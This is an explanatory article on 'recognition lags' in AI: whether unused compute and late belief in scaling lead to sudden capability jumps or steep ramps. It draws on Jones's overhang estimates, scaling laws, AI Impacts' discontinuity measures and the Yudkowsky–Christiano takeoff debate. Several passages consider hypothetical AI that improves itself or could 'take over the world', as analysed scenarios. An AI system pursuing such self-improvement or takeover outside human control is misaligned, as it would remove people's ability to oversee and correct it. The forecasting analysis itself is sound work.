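# Delays in Recognising the Value of Unused AI Capacity, and Whether They Cause Jumps

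## What a recognition lag is and how to measure one

In artificial intelligence (AI), a recognition lag is the time between when a capability becomes feasible and affordable and when people with resources act on it. In July 2020, the researcher Andy Jones described this situation as an "overhang", in which people have long been able to build a transformative AI system but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody finally builds one, it turns out to be much more capable than everyone expected. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next piece of text), and Jones worried that the world was already in an overhang.

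How such a delay ends matters because it affects how much warning people get. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a similar worry about a legal ban on AI progress. Chips would keep improving during the ban, capabilities would shoot up when it ended, and safety researchers would have less time to work with each new generation of models. Widespread disbelief could have the same effect. Some people expect the delay to end in a sudden jump in capability. Others expect a late, steep rise that still passes through every intermediate level. Still others think there was never much to catch up on, because the doubters were sensibly cautious or because some necessary part was missing.

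### Five dates

Between "someone could build this" and "this exists" lie several events, and each has its own date. The years below are invented.

| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| The system becomes feasible and affordable | 2010 |
| Someone demonstrates that the approach works | 2013 |
| Researchers in the field believe it | 2016 |
| Someone commits the money | 2017 |
| The resulting system runs | 2019 |

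Counting from the first event to the last gives a lag of nine years, and counting from the demonstration to the funding gives four. The funders hesitated for one year after the researchers were convinced. The last two of the nine years were spent on construction, so they do not count as hesitation. On the definition above, the recognition lag runs from 2010 to 2017. That makes it at most seven years, and shorter if something other than disbelief caused part of the delay.

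Lags in medicine have been measured inconsistently. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on the delay between medical research and its use. This delay is often said to average 17 years. Three publications did arrive at that number, but they measured different things: the time from original research to use in practice, the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and the time spanned by four generations of papers citing each other. The first added together estimates from studies of different stages. One stage was estimated at 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Most of the papers reviewed relied on publication dates, which are easy to find. Measuring recognition lags in AI is difficult for a similar reason, since people usually don't record when they changed their minds.

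Economists also use "recognition lag" for the time a government or central bank takes to notice a shock. They distinguish it from the "decision lag", the time officials then take to choose a response. For AI, "recognition lag" has to cover both delays, because outsiders can see when a company spent the money but rarely when its directors became convinced.

### Which delays count

A recognition lag is the part of a delay caused by disbelief. A rough test is to imagine that funders had been convinced a few years earlier, with everything else unchanged. Disbelief was the obstacle if they could have built the system then, but not if they would have run short of chips or data, or needed a method nobody had invented yet.

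The land speed record is a good test case. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause followed by a rapid catch-up, and this was the closest match with an outside cause. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record and two years of very fast gains followed. Failure to see what a jet engine could do for a car could explain only about five of those 24 years, because the war came first and private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. Even for those five years, lack of interest is an equally good explanation, since the record had so little economic or military value.

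The graph for optical cables is even neater, with a clear trend, a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. Here the recognition lag was roughly zero. Progress paused because the next generation of cable required three technical changes to work at the same time, and engineers needed longer to achieve that. The shape of a curve is therefore not enough to establish why progress paused without evidence of what people lacked.

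Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has drawn this distinction for neural networks, the programs of many simple connected units that underlie modern AI. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, quotes him as saying that the ideas existed but the data and computing power were missing, and that once those arrived the field still needed "conviction". On that account, the recognition lag starts only when the data and computing power are available. Sutskever is not a neutral source, since he was one of the people who had the conviction.

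A weakness of the test is that parts can be missing because people doubted the method. For example, an enormous dataset may not exist because nobody trusted the method enough to pay for it. A strict count of the lag excludes years when such a part was missing, because a sudden change of belief would not have produced the system that same year. A looser count includes those years and gives a longer lag. The starting date is also much easier to determine in hindsight, when the method is known and people can work out which year's hardware would have been enough to run it.

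A shorter recognition lag is not always better, because a field that believed every promising demonstration straight away would also adopt many unproven practices. Morris and colleagues cite the treatment of heart attacks, where the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs took six years to become a standard recommendation. Doctors in the same field also gave lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

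### Compute, scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training corrects repeatedly using small pieces of text, called tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) count about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and roughly four to work back through the network and correct it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so each token took about a trillion operations. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, its whole training run took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is about 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest runs have likely passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is more than 300 times as many as GPT-3's.

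A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, data and size. For language models the error, or loss, is a penalty for giving a low probability to the text that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050 when developers use the compute optimally and have enough data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers can use scaling laws to estimate the improvement from a larger run before paying for it. These estimates bear directly on when people come to believe that more compute will help. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents may not be universal and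 that the form of the curve may be an artefact of the fitting.

The scaling hypothesis is a bigger claim, that simple neural networks keep gaining general ability as compute, data and size grow. *The Scaling Hypothesis* presents a strong version, in which researchers who have a design that scales need only train ever larger networks for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge, because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen attributes a weaker version to Google's laboratory DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers must still invent the components of a mind piece by piece. The curves show how far error falls but not what a model with that error will be able to do, so a researcher in 2020 could accept every published scaling law and still reject the hypothesis. Even Branwen, an enthusiast, knew of nobody who could say what larger models would learn.

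### Slack

Slack, which many writers call overhang, is the ratio between the scale of AI system that someone could build with existing resources and the scale actually built. If a company could afford a $1bn training run and the largest run so far cost $10m, the slack is 100. Jones thought it was at least that large for the big technology companies in 2020. For a university laboratory that could raise at most $10m, the slack on the same day would be 1, meaning none. Anyone reporting slack therefore has to specify whose slack it is as well as the date.

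Slack and lag are different quantities, and converting one into the other requires a growth rate. Suppose the largest system stays the same size for two years. If affordable scale doubles every two years, as in the usual statement of Moore's law, the slack at the end is 2. If affordable scale grows fivefold a year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure for the recent growth of actual training compute, the slack is 25. The slack shrinks only when actual scale grows faster than affordable scale, and how long that takes depends on the gap between the two rates.

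Slack reflects a mistake when a larger AI system would have been worth its price but the people who could have paid for it didn't think so. Slack alone isn't evidence of such a mistake, since many companies could afford a much larger headquarters than the one they have.

### Jumps and ramps

To tell whether progress jumped, you need to compare the new result with what the old trend would have produced. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the new result's distance above the old trend by the trend's yearly rate, which gives the size of the jump in years of progress. The group calls a jump of more than ten years a moderate discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years a large one.

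Suppose the best score on a test is 40 points and has been rising by 4 points a year. Two years later, a new system scores 96. The trend predicted 48, so the new score is 48 points above the trend, a jump equal to twelve years of progress at the earlier rate.

Suppose the score still goes from 40 to 96 in those two years, but as a ramp, through eight quarterly releases that each add 7 points. The trend predicted one point per quarter, so the first release is 6 points too high, or a year and a half ahead. No release is close to ten years ahead. After two fast steps in a row, AI Impacts would normally treat the faster rate as the new trend, and the later releases would not stand out. If the developers had kept the first seven versions private, outsiders would have recorded a jump.

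This measure can hide the jump that follows a recognition lag, because it subtracts the years that actually passed. If the score had stayed at 40 for ten years and then risen to 80 overnight, the discontinuity would be zero, because the old trend would also have reached 80 by then. Yet people would have seen ten years of progress arrive in one night. For a delay followed by a catch-up, it makes sense to report the figure both with and without the subtraction.

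The choice of trend matters just as much. Compute grows exponentially, so the calculation uses growth factors instead of points. Closing a hundredfold slack overnight equals less than three years of progress if the earlier trend was fivefold growth a year, and about thirteen if it was a doubling every two years. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the size of the steamship Great Eastern is around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The group found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. It chose trends that looked likely to contain one, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

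Whether something counts as a jump also depends on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. People discussing AI tend to switch between spending, compute, benchmark scores and economic effects without saying so.

If a company raises its spending on a training run a hundredfold, from $10m to $1bn, compute may rise by less if the order drives up chip prices, or by more if chips have become cheaper since the last run. If compute does rise a hundredfold, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a loss about 21% lower, which could mean a huge gain on one benchmark and almost none on another. Scores can also leap without extra training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved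 sharply once users prompted them to work step by step.

Economic effects have their own delays. According to the same report, AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often take another three to five years to come into wide use in hospitals. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. This gap concerns systems that already run, unlike slack, which concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

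## The case that late recognition causes a jump

The argument that late recognition causes a jump has four premises. First, unused capacity builds up unnoticed, because the largest AI systems stay small while chips get cheaper and technology companies get richer. Second, one striking result shows everyone what a much bigger system could do. Third, companies already have the money to build one, so they don't need to earn it first from products built on mid-sized systems. Fourth, spending more makes AI systems more capable. If all four hold, the field makes progress in a single generation of models that it could have made over several years.

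Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of a debate, compares an overhang to a company that has never had a sales department. Its engineers design better products every year, but it sells almost none of them. When the chief executive finally hires a sales team, sales go from near zero to millions of units overnight. But this requires the chief executive to ignore an obvious source of profit for years, which most chief executives don't do.

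A company might pass up a profit if it believed the profit wasn't there. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) described Google's two AI laboratories as being in roughly this position. They had the hardware, budgets and people to build something larger than GPT-3. In Branwen's account, neither thought it was passing up anything, because Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term results to gamble on size and DeepMind believed only the weaker version of the scaling hypothesis.

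Of the argument's four premises, sudden recognition matters most. Anyone can check company accounts to see whether the money is there. Capability can respond smoothly to compute and still jump if compute jumps. But if recognition is gradual, budgets rise in steps and a series of intermediate systems uses up the unused capacity.

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI that transforms it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and prominent opponent of the jump view, expects this transition to be gradual. Yet in a text chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He just doubts that people will leave so much value unused.

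### Jones's arithmetic

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, Jones put the cost of the compute for training GPT-3 at about $5m and guessed that labour cost another $10m. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20bn a year on research and development and another $20bn on capital investment, for a total of $120bn, which he rounded down to $100bn. A $1bn project would use 1% of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising money in rounds of $2bn for a technology that was much further from market.

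A hundred times GPT-3's compute would have cost $500m at the same price. Jones concluded that technology companies could plausibly pay to scale up compute by a further 100 to 1,000 times very soon, and he expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. He thought this only required executives to stop treating language models as blue-sky research and start considering how many quarters the models would take to make a profit.

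He also thought the compute could be much cheaper. The $5m estimate assumed Nvidia V100 chips at $10,000 each, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day (a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second). A $1,000 gaming card could in principle provide a petaflop/s-day for about $25. The prices differed partly because Nvidia charged cloud companies high prices and partly because the $5m estimate ignored some of the circuits in the chips. The two prices give the following costs for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days and for larger runs.

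| Training compute | At $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | At $25 per petaflop/s-day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.6m | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | $364m | $9.1m |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $3.6bn | $91m |

Jones treated the $25 as a lower bound that nobody would reach in practice, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner. His figure for a model a thousand times larger was $1bn, which implies a price of around $275. The conclusion doesn't depend on which price is right, because even the most expensive entry in the table is under 4% of what the three companies spent each year.

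Jones noted that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, mostly because developers were spending more. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes less than two years and a thousandfold increase about three, but at the pace of Moore's law a thousandfold increase takes about 20. So the forecast increase would be a very large jump only if the earlier growth in spending was about to end.

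### What might have stood in the way

Money was the easiest constraint to meet. Jones also discussed others, of which chip supply was the most concrete. GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year. These were worth $5m, or about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a model a hundred times larger would need a full quarter's sales. Three companies each ordering one would have needed nine months of Nvidia's output, leaving nothing for other customers. Jones accepted that several such projects could exhaust the supply and that Nvidia could hardly raise production within months. A jump could still happen, but "within months" is optimistic for everyone except the first buyer.

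Jones was less worried about data. The amount of text a model needs was thought to rise with the square root of its compute, so a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books contain more words than that, and books are a small part of what people write. He therefore expected that a company could gather enough text once it decided the text was useful.

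Networking worried him more. Connecting 500 chips to train a single model is already difficult, and a thousandfold increase means connecting 500,000. He admitted he didn't know enough about distributed training to judge, but he thought engineers could probably design algorithms that work around the problem. Testing those algorithms might take longer than a few months.

In theory, the most serious constraint was a possible breakdown of the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to stop holding at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. If that had been a real limit on capability, most of the $1bn would have bought very little, and the premise that more spending produces more capability would have failed almost immediately. Jones guessed that the limit came from the short passages of text used in the experiments, or that he had misunderstood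 it. This was a weak answer to a serious problem, although developers have since trained models with far more compute and the models have kept improving.

GPT-3 was also limited to 2,048 tokens at a time. The computation the standard design needs rises with the square of the number of tokens, so Jones didn't expect models to handle a whole novel soon.

Two commercial constraints remained. If many companies built similar models, competition would push profits towards zero, because a trained model has no protection equivalent to a drug patent. Jones doubted this would deter anyone while there was so much human work left to replace. Larger models would also cost more to run. GPT-3 produced about 500 pages of text per dollar. With a model a thousand times larger, a page would cost about $2, which is still cheap compared with a human writer.

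Most of these replies are plausible. The answers on data and running costs suggest that a much larger model was possible. Jones conceded that chips and networking would cause delays, and these might last longer than the months he had forecast. His list also left out the most important constraint, whether the executives would be convinced.

### Secrets and boardrooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the debate, has argued for many years that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. In September 2021 he criticised *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay setting out the gradual view. In his most relevant objection, he borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", which is something that people could find out but few know. Thiel thinks innovation slowed in rich countries because people stopped believing in secrets and so stopped looking for them.

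Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress requires a world without secrets, where the path to powerful AI is known and many rich companies understand how profitable it is and invest in every promising branch as soon as it opens. Otherwise, someone could spend $1bn on the key path before anyone else has spent $100m on it. He offered Covid-19 as evidence that the real world doesn't work like this. If people acted on everything they could know, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before the pandemic, because somebody would have worked out what they would be worth.

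The two sums refer to spending on the key path, and the field as a whole may be spending far more. On Yudkowsky's account, a trillion dollars could go into AI research while the system that mattered was an odd prototype outside mainstream research. This makes his argument harder to refute than Jones's. The slack Jones describes would disappear as soon as companies started spending heavily on large language models, but a secret could stay undiscovered however much they spent on other approaches.

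OpenAI in 2020 fits this case fairly well. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the company as making a start-up's bet that scaling works, an important truth that others had missed. Competitors could have copied the method fairly easily. Unusually for a secret, OpenAI kept publishing it, but most people who read the papers didn't believe them.

Christiano's essay also contains the simpler argument that progress will be gradual because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. Yudkowsky replied that this may well be true and still make no difference, because the slightly worse system might not be the one whose exciting result persuades a board to put $100m into scaling. Funding could then jump from nothing to the full amount even if engineers can trace a smooth series of improvements from one prototype to the next.

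Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about a slightly better benchmark score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, although the rate of progress is the same. A board that responds to visible results would ignore the first tripling and invest heavily in the second.

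The boardroom point is strongest against the idea that every useful step attracts its proper share of investment. It doesn't show that the step that finally persuades the board will be large. A small improvement in ease of use may win the directors over, in which case people have already seen most of what the new system can do in a close predecessor. Any jump would then have to come from what the company builds next with the new money.

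### The Wright Flyer, the atomic pile and AlphaGo

Yudkowsky's examples of prototypes that came from outside mainstream investment include the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first atomic pile and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. All surprised people, but for different reasons.

The atomic pile is the clearest case of a physical threshold. In a chain reaction each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the reaction grows only if the multiplication factor is above 1. A reaction that starts with a thousand neutrons will have died out after 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999, but will have about 22 million neutrons if it is 1.001. An almost critical pile did exist before the critical one, as Yudkowsky says, but only for about an hour. Earlier belief in the pile would not have made this change gradual.

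Disbelief played some part. According to Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. But physicists had discovered fission only at the end of 1938, so there was little time for slack to build up. Much of the work towards a bomb was also simply construction. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the physicist Edward Teller's recollection that Niels Bohr had said nobody could separate the necessary uranium without turning the country into a gigantic factory. Bohr later told him the Americans had done just that. The headlines about Hiroshima shocked the public because the government had kept the project secret.

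Flight also has a threshold. Yudkowsky points out that the prototypes the Wrights built before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He credits the brothers' success to their focus on stability and their wind tunnel, which few others had thought to use. A richer backer who believed in flight a few years earlier would still have lacked what the brothers learned from the tunnel. Strictly speaking, then, the delay came from a missing method, although someone might have found it sooner if more people had taken flight seriously.

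AlphaGo is the closest example of late recognition. Go programs improve by degrees, with no threshold comparable to leaving the ground. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to the AI of its time but still broke the trend in playing strength. Small groups had been writing Go programs for years, but only DeepMind had a team of about 15 people backed by a large company's specialised chips. It applied existing resources to a problem that had received very few of them.

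AlphaGo isn't evidence that companies overlook large profits. A champion Go program earned prestige but not much revenue, so other companies may have been right to leave the problem alone. Christiano attributes the gain to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, and thinks it was worth only a few years of progress. Jones's forecast depended on a combination of slack that had built up over a long time, a large commercial prize and a sudden rush of money, and none of the three examples has all of these.

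Historical examples can only partly settle this question. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of debate to a game of tennis in which one side cites the atomic bomb and the other answers with the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky conceded that surprising inventions may dominate the history he knows because historians prefer interesting cases. He also accepted that powerful AI might come from the area where everyone was already investing, though he thought this less likely.

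### People change their minds at different times

The obvious objection to this argument is that a striking result doesn't persuade everyone at once. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* reports that well-regarded thinkers were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wright Flyer. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that the first common reaction to GPT-3 was disappointment at how little such a huge model had gained on benchmarks. Within about six months, researchers were claiming that they had expected the result all along.

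Jones's prediction had the same problem. No project of the size he predicted appeared within months, and after nine months he said that he had mistaken his own reaction for a typical one. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety and knew of nobody else who had done so because of GPT-3. He still believed the slack existed, but thought that convincing the people with the budgets was much harder than he had expected.

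Yudkowsky's essay is also awkward for the jump view. As Grace (2021) restates it, no future development will make the danger of artificial general intelligence so obvious that everyone knows that everyone else knows, and that people can act on it without embarrassment. If no event can do that for danger, it is unclear why one would do it for profit. Profit may be easier to see than the danger of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because a company can watch its competitor's revenue.

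The same mechanism can also make a jump more likely. Suppose many executives privately suspect that scaling works but don't want to look foolish by being first. They all wait, so outsiders think they don't believe in it. Once one respected company commits, the fear of looking foolish disappears for all of them in the same week. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes the launch of ChatGPT this way, as a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the big companies although nobody had predicted it.

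The cost of the largest training run can jump even if companies recognise the value of larger runs at different times. Suppose the largest run so far cost $10m, ten companies could each afford one for $1bn, and one of them is persuaded each year that it is worthwhile. Total spending rises steadily for a decade. But if the first company persuaded spends its $1bn immediately, the largest run becomes a hundred times more expensive in the first year.

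The more damaging version of the objection is that a single company also changes its mind gradually. A half-convinced board can pay for a $50m run before deciding whether to spend $1bn. Jones put the chance that Google was right to hold back at 30% or more, and said it would still be mad not to spend $1bn on the remaining chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology. That shows the bet is worth making, but not that the company has to spend all the money at once. The board would learn a good deal from a $50m run about whether to continue. Skipping it makes sense only if the board is already convinced or fears that a competitor will get there first.

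OpenAI more or less skipped the intermediate model sizes with GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, released the year before, and about ten times as many as the largest comparable model from anyone else. But that step cost about $5m in compute. The next hundredfold step would have cost about $500m, and according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the companies with that kind of money didn't believe in scaling.

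## The case that late recognition causes a steep ramp

The case for a ramp starts from the point that a company that expects to profit from a $1bn training run could usually have profited from a smaller one a little earlier. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected powerful AI to transform the world within a few years, but he thought weaker systems would come first and would already be changing the economy. Writers usually call this a "slow takeoff", which is misleading because on this view AI starts to affect the world well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

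### Half the money, six months earlier

Suppose somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI system that could take over the world. Christiano argued that it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier. The cheaper system would have transformed the world, though not taken it over, and its owner would have made "absurd profits" for six months.

The same reasoning applies to the cheaper system, so someone should have built one at a quarter of the price six months before that. Halving the price every six months takes you back from $1bn to $10m in about three years and four months. Jones thought the largest companies might close a hundredfold slack within months. In this example they take more than three years and build about six systems of intermediate size. This is still a steep ramp, since spending quadruples every year. Christiano's halving and six months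 are only illustrative, so the real ramp could be faster or slower.

The first system in such a series is usually poor. In their 2021 chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing computer code. Yudkowsky thought its initial ability was surprisingly high. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful, and that it would improve fairly smoothly as OpenAI made it bigger. He thought the important question was whether developers build the first version before or after it would be a very big deal, and that they build it somewhat before. He guessed that Codex's income would quickly reach a level below $10m a year and then double every year.

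Income like this attracts investors, who pay for a larger system, which earns more. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100m a year. He expected most of its later growth, measured on a log scale, to come in years when its value less than tripled. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes more than four years.

A week later, in a conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thinks a system that could turn itself into a superintelligence in two hours must come after a worse system that needed two years. He guessed that the time needed halves every year, which would put about 13 years between the two systems. The slower one would have finished long before anyone could build the faster one.

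Christiano therefore expects AI to take over AI research when it is about as fast as the human researchers, because there is no reason for the takeover to be delayed until AI is thousands of times faster. Until then, AI output might double once a year. After the takeover, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, any number of them fit into one year. So his ramp could end very abruptly, although it passes through every intermediate level.

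Cotra pointed out that this brings the two men closer than they sound. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours or in a couple of years, and Christiano expects roughly the longer period. Much of their disagreement is about what happens before then, and whether weaker systems will already have changed the world.

### Why the gain in Go was cheap

Christiano expects the steepest progress in fields where few people work. Nobody has made the easy improvements yet, so a moderate amount of money buys a lot of progress. He doesn't think this happens often in fields that matter, because people usually neglect a problem when solving it isn't worth much.

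Go was a field of this kind. For example, a single programmer did most of the work on the Go program Zen. According to Christiano, the slack in Go was real, and a large laboratory like DeepMind could use it cheaply.

The size of the gain is harder to establish. Christiano first estimated it at a few years of progress, then worked it out in the second chat using stones, a unit of playing strength based on the head start a weaker player receives. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best were strong amateurs. Four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, which was roughly on trend. DeepMind had gained about one of those stones by using more computing power during the game.

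DeepMind's published ratings put its later program AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used during play, and something more because a program's games against versions of itself tend to exaggerate its rating. His final estimate was "probably 10" years ahead, up from about five at the start of the conversation.

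That puts the gain at AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the measure in hindsight because it made the trend look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky still wanted to know whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo's victory, which would be much better evidence than an explanation afterwards.

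Even at ten years, Christiano's explanation still fits, because it predicts large gains in neglected fields. But it makes late recognition more dangerous in any field that is both neglected and important. Christiano and colleagues discussed the worst case, in which AI that improves itself turns out to be a neglected problem like Go. Christiano accepted that if work on it grew from a few individuals to a $10bn effort at Google within a few years, the final stage could be even faster than his series of doublings. He also agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI research by AI improved the way AlphaZero did.

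He thinks this is unlikely because inventions tend to become industries before they matter much. The Wright Flyer had little practical value until people had greatly improved aeroplanes, and by then many more people were working on them. The atomic bomb is the hardest case for him, and he called it close to the limit of what he finds plausible for AI. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. By his estimate, it would have needed a few more years and a few tens of billions more to offer clearly more destruction per dollar than ordinary weapons. It also took place in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, so it was not the work of a small, unnoticed group.

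### Two conditions for changing his mind

If neglect makes large gains possible, heavy spending should make them rare. Christiano said that once people are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, it is hard for anyone to pull far ahead, though it could still happen. A project may suddenly start working when somebody adds a missing trick, but the best laboratories have usually found that trick already. A new competitor can also improve faster than the leaders, but he expects it to release its product while it is still slightly worse than theirs, so people would see it coming.

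He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already becoming predictable in this way, with new methods increasingly having about the same effect as a modest increase in model size. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, is the innovation people most often credit for modern language models. Speaking from memory, Christiano said that an older design called the LSTM, with some ongoing fixes, was behind the transformer by a factor of only about three. If that means the LSTM needs three times the compute, the gap equals about eight months of compute growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

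In 2021 he estimated that the world was spending around $10bn a year on AI research and $100bn a year on hardware research. He expected this to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. One of the things he said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view was a rapid increase in spending. If the field went from $100bn of research spending in its entire history to $1tn in a single year, he would expect something closer to a jump.

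That condition is extreme. If spending doubled every year, each year's budget would about equal everything spent before it. A field that had already spent $100bn would spend about $100bn in the following year and about $800bn three years after that, and researchers would have several rounds of results to learn from. Under Christiano's condition, the field would spend ten times its previous total in one year, with no intermediate rounds. This condition can be checked against actual spending since 2020.

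However, Christiano's condition concerns the field's total spending, which hardly changes if one company raises its largest run from $10m to $1bn. He would reply that a profitable run at half the price should have come first. But that depends on somebody having noticed the profit, so his condition doesn't rule out the jump that Jones had in mind.

The other condition is that people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day start. Suppose AI systems could make research twice as fast as normal this year, four times as fast next year and eight times as fast the year after. A laboratory that adopts each system as it appears speeds up in three steps, while one that holds out until the third year jumps from normal speed to eight times normal speed in a day.

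The ramp would also be harder to slow down than the jump Jones predicted, because the AI systems are already running. People only have to start using them to speed up research, which then speeds up everything else.

This counts as a recognition lag if people held out because they doubted that the AI systems could help. Christiano specified reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, which would include a legal ban or a fear of losing control, but the effect on research speed is the same either way. He considers such a refusal unlikely because he expects companies to use AI mainly to improve hardware and software. His argument for a ramp therefore depends on people acting reasonably promptly on what they know.

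### Profits that nobody collects

Yudkowsky's main reply is that Christiano assumes a world without overlooked paths. This weakens the argument about raising half the money six months earlier, because nobody raises money for a path they don't know is profitable. It does much less to weaken the claim that progress is steadier in crowded fields. A commenter on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion pointed out that a ramp doesn't require a world with no secrets. Different companies could each discover one worth $1bn, and these discoveries would add up to accelerating growth. The ramp view only rules out a single secret large enough to take the world from ordinary growth to something unrecognisable. The disagreement is then about the size of the biggest secret, which neither man had a way to measure.

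Yudkowsky argued that if even financial markets react late and in wild swings, there is little reason to expect investment in AI to be early and smooth. Markets have many more participants than the AI industry, and selling a share is much easier than building a chip factory. His example came from September 2021, when shares connected with the Chinese property company Evergrande were falling sharply. He said he had read about the company's troubles several weeks earlier. Christiano noted that the wider market had drifted down by 2.5% over two weeks before falling another 1.5% in a few days, and told readers to draw whatever lesson they wanted. Yudkowsky said he had meant the much larger swings around Evergrande itself.

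The comparison is awkward for Christiano, but it only shows delays of weeks, and a hundredfold slack takes much longer to build up. Christiano has also acknowledged evidence of this kind in AI. He wrote that he constantly sees things that seem to support Yudkowsky, including laboratories "failing to make investments in scaling", but that he sees significantly more evidence on the other side.

Yudkowsky also disputes the idea that a slightly worse system has a slightly smaller effect. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or the currency that, a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. If a weak version earns almost nothing, it can't attract the money for the next version. The series of profitable steps then breaks down even when every investor is well informed.

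Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery, but they don't get 10% of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and that qualities nobody is optimising can change very suddenly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness throughout, so he expects it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows a small change in design can produce a great deal of new ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

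Christiano is more convincing than Yudkowsky where companies sell each version of a product and customers will pay for a modest improvement. His answer is weaker where a system is worthless until it is nearly complete, as in Yudkowsky's example of a self-driving car that can handle 99% of situations on the road. Commercial language models fit Christiano's description better, because a model that can only draft emails still has buyers.

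### Waiting for the world economy to double

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in a way that could be checked. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. The world economy has grown by 3 to 4% a year since 2010, and at that rate it doubles in about 20 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If growth ramps up from 4% to 100% a year, it should spend some time near 19%, whereas a jump would skip that stage.

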